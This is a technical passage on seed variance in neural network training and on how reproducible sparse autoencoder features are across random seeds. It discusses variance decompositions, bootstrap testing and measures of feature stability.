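| What varied | Networks | Standard deviation between networks | Variance | Share of the all-varied variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 25 | 0.336 | 0.113 | 59% |
| Starting weights | 25 | 0.294 | 0.086 | 45% |
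| Data order | 24 | 0.221 | 0.049 | 25% |
| All three | 25 | 0.438 | 0.192 | 100% |
| None (same seeds) | 24 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 1% |

The three separate variances add up to 0.248, which is 129% of the variance with everything varied. (The paper gives each source's share of the standard deviation instead: 77%, 67% and 51%. Those shares would not add up to 100% even if the sources were perfectly additive, because it is variances that add.)

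The last row is a control. Networks trained with identical seeds still came out different because several GPUs add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding errors. The final weights differed by about 5–6% of their length, and by 33% in one run, but the FID barely changed. The effect of rounding is far too small to explain the 29% surplus.

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

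Here is an invented example with two sets of starting weights and two data orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weights 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both rows and both columns average 0.75, so neither the weights nor the order affects the score on average. The score depends entirely on their combination. Changing the weights with order 1 fixed moves the score by 0.10, as does changing the order with weights 1 fixed, so someone who ran only these two experiments would conclude that both sources matter equally. Each experiment gives a variance of 0.0025, the same as the variance of all four scores, so the two estimates add up to twice the total variance.

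The general case follows from the crossed model, with $a_i$ for the effect of starting weights $i$, $b_j$ for that of data order $j$ and $(ab)_{ij}$ for their interaction. Without evaluation noise, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$$

Statisticians call $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ the main effects. Now fix the data order and vary only the weights. The term $b_j$ becomes a constant and contributes no variance, but the interaction still changes with $i$. Averaged over the possible choices of the fixed data order, the experiment gives

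$$V_{\text{weights only}} = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$$

By the same argument, varying only the data order gives $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$. The sum of the two is

$$\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2\sigma_{ab}^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{total}} + \sigma_{ab}^2$$

so the interaction counts twice. With three sources, every two-way interaction counts twice and the three-way interaction counts three times:

$$\text{sum of parts} = \sigma^2_{\text{total}} + (\sigma_{ab}^2 + \sigma_{ac}^2 + \sigma_{bc}^2) + 2\sigma_{abc}^2$$

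For the image generators, the surplus is 0.056. Two-way interactions would make up 29% of the total variance if the surplus came only from them, and the three-way interaction would make up 15% if it were the only source.

If everyone used the same starting weights, the variance would fall from $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$ to $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$, a reduction of only $\sigma_a^2$. From the one-source experiment, we would expect a reduction of $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2$. Dufour and colleagues also warn that one-at-a-time experiments overestimate how much any single fix would help.

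We can't be very sure from these numbers alone that the surplus is real. If the scores are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of almost 30% of its value. The standard error of the surplus is therefore about 0.07, which is larger than the surplus itself. For the same reason, training noise could easily have come out ahead of starting weights by chance.

A second experiment provides better evidence. It crossed 10 sets of starting weights with 15 pairs of a data order and a noise sequence. (Two of the 150 networks failed to train.) If starting weights had only a main effect, the ten sets would rank in nearly the same order for every pair. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.41. The set with the best average ranked first for only 5 of the 15 pairs, and the set with the worst average ranked last for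 8. Most sets ranked in the top three for at least one pair and in the bottom three for at least one other. So some starting weights are better than others, but a lab can't assume that the best set for one data order will also be the best for another.

Ranking the 15 pairs separately for each set of starting weights instead gave a W between 0.11 and 0.13, close to the 0.10 that ten unrelated rankings would average. Data order and noise together therefore seem to have almost no main effect. If so, nearly all the variance involves the starting weights, and varying them alone should have reproduced nearly all of it, but it reproduced only 45%. One possible explanation is that the one-source experiment used a single data order and a single noise sequence that together produced unusually little variation. The variance decomposition predicts the reproduced share only on average over data orders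 and noise sequences. Dufour and colleagues summarise the grid with rankings rather than variance components, so the question remains open.

### When any one source produces all the variance

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found a much more extreme case, in which varying any one of three sources of randomness made accuracy vary about as much as varying all of them. Jordan trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, with separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation (random flips, shifts and cut-outs applied to the images). After 64 passes through the data, with 4,000 runs per condition, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the starting weights varied and 0.160% when all three sources varied. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation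 gave a similar standard deviation.

Varying the weights, the data order, or the augmentation alone reproduces roughly the total variance, so the three variances add up to about three times the total. Any component that does not involve the weights must therefore be close to zero, and the same is true for data order and augmentation. Only the three-way interaction involves all three sources, so it must hold nearly all the variance.

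Training amplified any small change until the outcome was effectively a new random draw, so the result above does not mean that particular weights suit particular data orders in a way a person could understand. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start and kept the seeds the same. After 128 passes, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether starting weights or data order mattered more, but for networks like these the question has no useful answer.

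The effect of each source depends on the training, though. After a single pass, each source alone produced 25–40% less variance than all three together. In the image generators, rounding errors made the weights diverge but had little effect on the FID. Researchers therefore can't assume that varying one source will capture the effects of the others.

Language models can behave similarly. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a large version of BERT, an early language model, on four classification tasks. Fine-tuning adds a final layer, and its 2,048 weights were the only ones of the model's 340 million that started at random values. They crossed 25 seeds for these weights with 25 seeds for the data order on three tasks, and 15 with 15 on the fourth.

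On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, the standard deviation over all 625 runs was 0.061. With one of the two seeds fixed, it averaged 0.058 or 0.059, depending on which. The squares of those two add up to 1.84 times the total variance, and on the other tasks the figure is between 1.7 and 1.9. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute comparably. That is true, but fixing either one removes less than a tenth of the variance on MRPC. Part of the reason is that some runs collapsed and did little better than always guessing the commonest answer, and which runs collapsed depended largely on the combination of seeds. (There was one run per combination, so the surplus also includes any randomness that neither seed controlled.)

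They also report that the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task, for both weights and data order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who picks the best and worst of 25 seeds after seeing the scores will find a gap. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of possible pairs, which is 300 for 25 seeds and 105 for 15. Only two of the eight comparisons then stay below 0.05: starting weights on MRPC, and data order on SST, a task about the sentiment of film reviews.

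### Why sequential decompositions depend on the order

Analysts often make the shares add up to exactly 100% by taking the sources in order and assigning to each one every component that involves it and has not already been assigned. This method assigns all of the first source's interactions with the others to that source. On MRPC, whichever of the two sources came first would get more than 90% of the variance, and the other would get less than 10%.

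Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, worked this out exactly for a simple network with two linear layers. The first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training fits only the second. Its predictions vary for three reasons: the training samples ($s$), the noise in their labels ($l$) and the initial weights ($i$). If $V_s$ is the main effect of the samples, $V_{si}$ the interaction between samples and initial weights, and so on, two of the six possible orders give:

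| Source | Order: labels, samples, weights | Order: labels, weights, samples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | $V_l + V_{sl} + V_{li} + V_{sli}$ | $V_l + V_{sl} + V_{li} + V_{sli}$ |
| Samples | $V_s + V_{si}$ | $V_s$ |
| Initial weights | $V_i$ | $V_i + V_{si}$ |

The only difference is where $V_{si}$ goes. In the plotted setting, it is often the largest component, so the samples dominate the variance in the first order and the initial weights dominate in the second. d'Ascoli and colleagues had earlier used the second order and argued that label noise and initial weights were the main causes of variance. If they had used the first order on the same network, they would have attributed much of the variance to the samples.

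A symmetric analysis of variance avoids this because it lists all seven components separately and assigns no interaction to a single source:

$$V = V_s + V_l + V_i + V_{sl} + V_{si} + V_{li} + V_{sli}$$

Adding terms from this list gives any sequential version, but one sequential version is not enough to recover the list. Unlike the sequential shares, the list shows that label noise has no main effect in this model and acts only in combination with the samples, with or without the initial weights. Without label noise, averaging the predictions of many networks trained on the same data from different initial weights would remove the variance $V_i + V_{si}$.

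The symmetric version requires more runs to estimate. Lin and Dobriban could calculate their components from theory, but an experimenter needs a full grid of combinations, plus repeated runs to separate the highest-order interaction from noise.

### Resampling both seeds and test examples

All of these experiments also share a source of variance that has nothing to do with training, namely the test set. Jordan asked how much of the spread in accuracy would remain if the test set were unlimited. For a test set of $n$ images, the estimate is

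$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{err}_k)\right)$$

Here $\text{err}_S$ is a network's error rate on the whole test set and $\text{err}_k$ is its error on image $k$, both varying over training runs. The subtracted part is the variance that would arise if mistakes on different images were independent. In 60,000 runs, the observed standard deviation was 0.149%, and the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.033%. About 95% of the variance between seeds came from different networks getting different images wrong, which 10,000 images were too few to average out. A seed's unusually good score therefore mostly reflected luck on that particular test set.

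Runs with different seeds sometimes do differ in quality. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large on MRPC, the standard deviation across runs was 2.24% on the test set and an estimated 2.08% after removing the test set's sampling noise. A comparison therefore has to allow for variation from both the seeds and the test examples.

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose, to go with their 25 copies of BERT. (Deutsch and colleagues developed a similar method for summarisation metrics around the same time.) A bootstrap imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already in hand. To compare two training recipes whose models share seeds, it goes like this:

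1. Score every model on every test example. This gives one table per recipe, with a row for each example and a column for each seed.
2. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Compute each recipe's average score on the drawn seeds and examples, using the same draws for both recipes, and take the difference.
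4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the differences around the original one estimates its error. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the supposed improvement has the wrong sign.

The shared draws in step 3 pair the two recipes by seed. If seed 7 gives good models under both recipes, drawing it three times raises both averages, and the increase mostly cancels in their difference.

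For unpaired recipes, step 2 draws seeds separately for each recipe but still uses the same drawn test examples for both. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages over those runs within each repetition. If the baseline is a single published model, Sellam and colleagues recommend bootstrapping only the recipe with many seeds and reporting where the baseline falls in the resulting distribution. This does not measure how much the baseline's own recipe varies.

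Their example concerns gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, over 60 occupations, between a system's lean towards male or female pronouns and the real share of men and women in each job. Among the 25 original models, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The team then trained each model a little longer on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001.

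Next they trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. These had no partners among the old ones, so the comparison with the first treatment was unpaired. The results depend heavily on what the bootstrap resamples:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Change in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |

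Resampling only the seeds limits the conclusion to those 60 occupations, and resampling only the occupations limits it to those 50 models. Only the last row tests whether training from scratch reduces the bias further for new models and other occupations, and the evidence there is weak.

The proof that the method works assumes many seeds and many examples, so it doesn't cover a team with only three dictionaries. With three seeds, one resample in nine would consist of the same seed repeated three times. In the earlier paired example, all three differences were positive, so resampling the seeds alone would never produce a negative average, and the p-value would be exactly zero. The sign-flip test's minimum p-value of 0.25 better reflects how much evidence three pairs can provide.

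### Claims about a recipe and claims about a checkpoint

Interpretability papers often move without comment from claims about a checkpoint, a single set of trained weights, to claims about a training recipe, which also cover models that nobody has trained yet. For example, a paper might go from "This model has a feature for deception" to "Safety training creates a feature for deception."

Testing a claim about a single checkpoint does not require training more models. An auditor who wants to know what a particular deployed system contains would learn little from other models trained the same way, but still has to account for variation from the dictionary's random seeds and the sample of text.

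A claim about a training recipe requires several models from each recipe being compared, each with its own dictionaries. In the bias example, the original models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 and the treated ones from 0.0 to 0.4, so a team comparing one unrelated model of each kind could have found that the treatment made the bias worse.

Several fine-tuning runs from one base model can support a claim about fine-tuning that model, but a claim about fine-tuning in general needs several base models as well. Most teams cannot afford to pretrain those themselves, but public collections such as PolyPythias and the 25 copies of BERT let them train their dictionaries on models that differ only in their seeds.

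## How much of a dictionary depends on its random seed

Sparse autoencoders are trained networks too, and several teams have measured how much their features depend on the starting weights.

### Features that don't come back

Paulo and Belrose, whose dictionaries on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, studied a smaller model, Pythia 160M, in more detail. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of its sixth MLP, using the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text and again varying only the starting weights. Two of these dictionaries shared 42% of their features.

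After seven more training runs brought the total to nine dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have had no counterpart (0.58 to the eighth power). So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none.

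Features that don't reappear in a second run, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are often easy to interpret. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features score higher on average, but a feature with a good explanation may still not appear in a second run.

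The fraction of shared features was smaller in larger dictionaries and in those with a larger $k$, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

### The disagreement over TopK and L1

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, got the opposite ranking. They propose a score called the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $F$ features it is

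$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_P \sum_{j=1}^{F} \big|\cos\big(d^A_j,\, d^B_{P(j)}\big)\big|$$

Here $P$ is the Hungarian pairing, so the score is the average absolute cosine of the pairs, with no cutoff.

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and on Gemma-2-2B. Five of them are below. (A Gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature.)

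| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Part of the conflict may come from the score. An average and a count above a cutoff can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and half have 0.3, PW-MCC is 0.65 and the match rate at 0.7 is 50%. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC is higher, at 0.69, but the match rate is zero. (An average cosine also has no natural zero point, because even unrelated dictionaries contain some similar pairs, as the next section explains.)

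Dead features are probably a bigger reason. They get almost no training signal and stay near their random starting directions, so they rarely have close matches in a dictionary trained from another seed. Suppose 40% of a dictionary is dead and matches at 0.1, and the rest matches at 0.8. PW-MCC is then 0.52, even though the working features match well. Song and colleagues report that their L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries had more dead and rarely active features than TopK, and that the L1 similarities on Pythia were concentrated near zero. A low score of this kind mostly means that the training recipe leaves part of the dictionary unused.

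The choice of settings also matters. For each type, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, this was the smallest $k$ tried for TopK and the largest penalty tried for L1. The two types were therefore not compared at matched sparsity, and the best setting for either could lie outside the range tested.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. A dictionary meets what they call the spark condition if no two different combinations of $k$ or fewer features give the same activation. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a rich enough set of activations perfectly, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. On artificial data with 16 true features, and with the dictionary size and $k$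 set to their true values, TopK features had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for L1 features.

In the same kind of artificial data, too large a dictionary can cause runs to disagree. With 160 features to represent 80 true ones, TopK still reached a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but agreement between separate runs was only 0.77. Several learned features resembled the same true feature, and different runs learned different versions of it.

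### Ninety-six dictionaries on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, so each feature could be compared with those in 95 other dictionaries instead of just one. All the training runs used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

They define a feature's reappearance probability $p_i$ as the chance that a new run will contain a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If $X_i$ of the $N$ other runs contain such a feature, then

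$$X_i \sim \text{Binomial}(N, p_i), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

With $N = 95$, the standard error $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$ is at most about 0.05, which is precise enough to sort individual features. Two or three runs are not enough, because a feature with $p_i = 0.75$ would match in both of two other runs 56% of the time and look perfectly stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, with peaks at both ends of the distribution. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% of features must average roughly 0.6.

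These numbers give a rough variance decomposition. If a feature scores 1 when it matches in a given run and 0 when it doesn't, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. The shares above imply that lasting differences between features account for about half of that variance or more. Whether a feature reappears therefore depends largely on the feature itself, at least for new starting weights. The experiment doesn't show what effect a new data order would have.

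An average of 0.75 also means that two of these dictionaries match on about 75% of features, far more than the 42% on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes. These differences may explain the gap. The pairing rule does not, because Hungarian matching gave Gerasimov and colleagues almost the same matched features as nearest-neighbour matching.

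To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the rebuilt activations. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE captures) and did little harm to GPT-2's next-word predictions when they fed the altered activations back into the model. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage to both.

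Descriptions of unstable features tend to be about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

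The unstable features do carry some information, though. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. But the training made some of its features less likely to reappear across runs, presumably because less stable directions help reconstruct the activations.

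Finally, they repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cutoffs, so a high rate of reappearance depends on the activations and not only on SAE training. Many of the random model's features still got high explanation scores.

### How a subspace can return without its features

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, SAE features can't take negative values, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover a plane. One dictionary could have features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another covers the same plane with those three directions rotated by 60 degrees.

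| Activation of length 1 | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| At 0° | 1 × (0°) | 1 × (60°) + 1 × (300°) |
| At 60° | 1 × (0°) + 1 × (120°) | 1 × (60°) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with at most two active features. Yet each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. Comparing the planes the dictionaries span, rather than their individual features, would show perfect agreement.

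If $k$ leaves room for two active features, both dictionaries have zero error, so the starting weights determine which one a TopK SAE learns. An L1 penalty can break the tie. If most activations lie near 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the penalty per activation is about 1 for the first dictionary and about 2 for the second. A small $k$ has a similar effect, since these features then share only a few active places with the rest of the dictionary. This may partly explain why L1 SAEs and TopK SAEs with a small $k$ are more stable.

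For the real dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions the group fills. Put the decoder directions of a group into a matrix, take its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and divide each by their sum to get $q_1, q_2, \dots$. Then

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

For groups of equal size, the effective rank was 65% of the 768 available dimensions (about 500) for unstable features and 81% (about 620) for stable ones. The unstable features fill a smaller but still large space.

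They next took the main $r$ directions of one dictionary's unstable features and measured how much of the variance in another dictionary's unstable features lay within them. The share was nearly as large as for the dictionary the directions came from. This is convincing only for small $r$, because a random subspace of $r$ dimensions would contain $r/768$ of the variance on average.

A second test provides stronger evidence. A simple classifier learned to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one dictionary, and it worked almost equally well on another. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

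Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that figure. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so five evenly spaced directions in the plane would match any other direction in it. The SAEs must have left much of the plane empty or learned features that pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but don't claim that they explain all of them.

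### What predicts whether a feature returns

**Sparsity.** In the GPT-2 experiments, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$, again varying only the starting weights. After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

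Dead features explain some of that collapse, since 69% of the dictionary was dead at $k = 256$. Among live features, about 16% were stable. These activations have only 512 entries, so an SAE with 256 active features is not very sparse at all, and many different dictionaries can probably do the job. (Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it matches in both other runs, which is a looser test than 91 matches out of 95. Their percentages are not comparable with those for GPT-2.)

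Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose. L1 is more stable than TopK at similar sparsity. It is also more stable at similar explained variance, but then it needs almost three times as many active features. The training recipe includes an extra loss that revives dead features, which may be why these L1 dictionaries did so much better than those of Song and colleagues. Most likely, L1 features are more reproducible as long as they are alive. Settling this would require computing both scores on live features only, at matched sparsity.

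The evidence on how dictionary size affects overlap between seeds is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. On layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features barely changed the stable share (45% to 43%) or the unstable share (8% to 5%). They also report 52% and 10% for what appears to be the same 16,384-feature configuration, so differences of a few points mean little. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, however, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. Nearest-neighbour matching favours large dictionaries because each feature has more candidates to match.

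A larger dictionary may keep the common features and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that this should happen if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and training uses a suitable sparsity. They tested the idea on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features.

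Rare features are also less reproducible. Song and colleagues grouped the matched feature pairs of a TopK SAE by how often they were active, and the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most common. If enlarging a dictionary mainly adds rare features, the fraction of features shared across seeds can fall even though no common feature has disappeared.

Training on more data reduces the unstable share, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 setting, the share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

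When Ghosh and colleagues varied the training budget on Gemma-2-2B, the share of BatchTopK features that matched their 500-million-token reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For L1 SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% and 47% at the same budgets. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have stabilized.

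These dictionaries may not have been independent. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. Features have no fixed order, so matching numbers would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

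Lim and colleagues wanted to predict a feature's stability from a single run. They calculated six statistics for each feature, including how often it is active, how strongly it activates, and how crowded its neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

They had expected isolated features to be the stable ones, on the theory that every run would be forced to find them. The result was the reverse. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Activity frequency managed 0.610, and all six statistics together 0.869. (They left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict.)

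In a crowded region, a feature can easily clear the cutoff by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features are active on the same tokens. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90 at $k = 64$, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matched features therefore seem to be the same features, rather than arbitrary directions from a shared subspace.

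A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for one fitted on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2 Small it reached 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one fitted on that model's labels, but only after the statistics were rescaled to the new model. A team with only one dictionary could use such a predictor to flag doubtful features, though nobody has tested it on SAEs other than TopK.

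### The training text against the seed

The seed is not the largest influence on a dictionary. An informal comparison of 73 SAEs on GPT-2 Small changed one setting at a time and counted matching features. For dictionaries of 12,288 features, mostly trained on web text, the results were:

| What differed | Features that matched |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55% |
| SAE type | 54–60% |
| Value of $k$ (16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
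| Training text | 6–29% |

Each setting has only one comparison, so the differences among the first three rows could easily be chance. Changing the training text has a much larger effect. Overlap was lowest, at 6%, between dictionaries trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and RedPajama, a broad mixture of web pages, books and code. It was only 29% even between RedPajama and the Pile, which are both broad collections. The dictionaries trained on different texts appear to have used the same seed, which would, if anything, have raised their overlap.

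Peng and colleagues found that 26% to 59% of features in their embedding models matched between dictionaries trained on five different collections of text. They see this as a success for their theory because principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%. Both results fit the idea that an SAE learns the features common in its own training text. A team comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy should therefore train both dictionaries on the same text. Otherwise, the choice of text may produce most of the difference it finds.

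### Whether matched features do the same thing

Researchers often use features to change a model's behaviour, and for that purpose a similar direction may not be enough. Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into one vector per patch. To ablate a feature is to subtract its contribution from the activations and let the later layers run on what remains. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in a dictionary with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

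$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first.

Li trained five L1 SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A match counts as strong if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7.

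| Setting | All pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No weak match passed, nor did any pair in which the second SAE had random decoder directions or in which Li shuffled the partners. The usual cutoff therefore rules out these cases but lets through many pairs that are not interchangeable, up to 41% of them in the worst setting.

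A little algebra shows why. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activity patterns, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The best possible ratio is $r = c\rho$, which gives an error of $1 - (c\rho)^2$. This error is below 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, so two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach that threshold even if they are active in exactly the same places. The error can be computed without running the later layers, and Li found that it predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

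Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. This rescued at most 11 of the weak matches in any setting. Two dictionaries can share a subspace and still allow different edits. In the example of the plane, ablating the first dictionary's feature at 0 degrees from the activation at 60 degrees leaves a vector at 120 degrees. In the second dictionary, only the feature at 60 degrees is active, and subtracting any amount of it can't produce that vector.

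In the three settings, 8%, 33% and 57% of features passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries. The 8% came from the least sparse dictionaries, which averaged 552 active features per patch, although the layer also differed.

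## When the similarity score itself misleads

Song and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.47 between the L1 dictionaries they trained on Pythia-160M. Two unrelated dictionaries wouldn't score zero, so we need to know what they would score to judge that number.

### The best match among thousands of random directions

If dictionary B consists of $M$ directions drawn at random in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a feature of dictionary A and any one of them is usually tiny. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) shows that this cosine averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and that its square averages $1/d$, because the squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to one. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a typical random cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$.

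Matching, however, picks the largest of $M$ such values. In high dimensions the cosine is nearly normal, and the chance that one random direction exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $M$ directions, the expected number above $t$ is $M$ times that, which falls to one at

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}$$

For $d = 768$ and $M = 16{,}384$, this gives 0.159. The shortcut runs a little high, because the true tail is thinner than $e^{-dt^2/2}$. An exact calculation uses the distribution $F$ of a single cosine. All $M$ values stay below $t$ with probability $F(t)^M$, and the average of the best match comes to 0.143, four times the typical random cosine. (Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the limiting distributions of the most extreme angles.) The same calculation for other sizes gives:

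| Dimensions | Features in the dictionary | Typical random cosine | Average best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.088 | 0.299 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.167 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | 0.143 |
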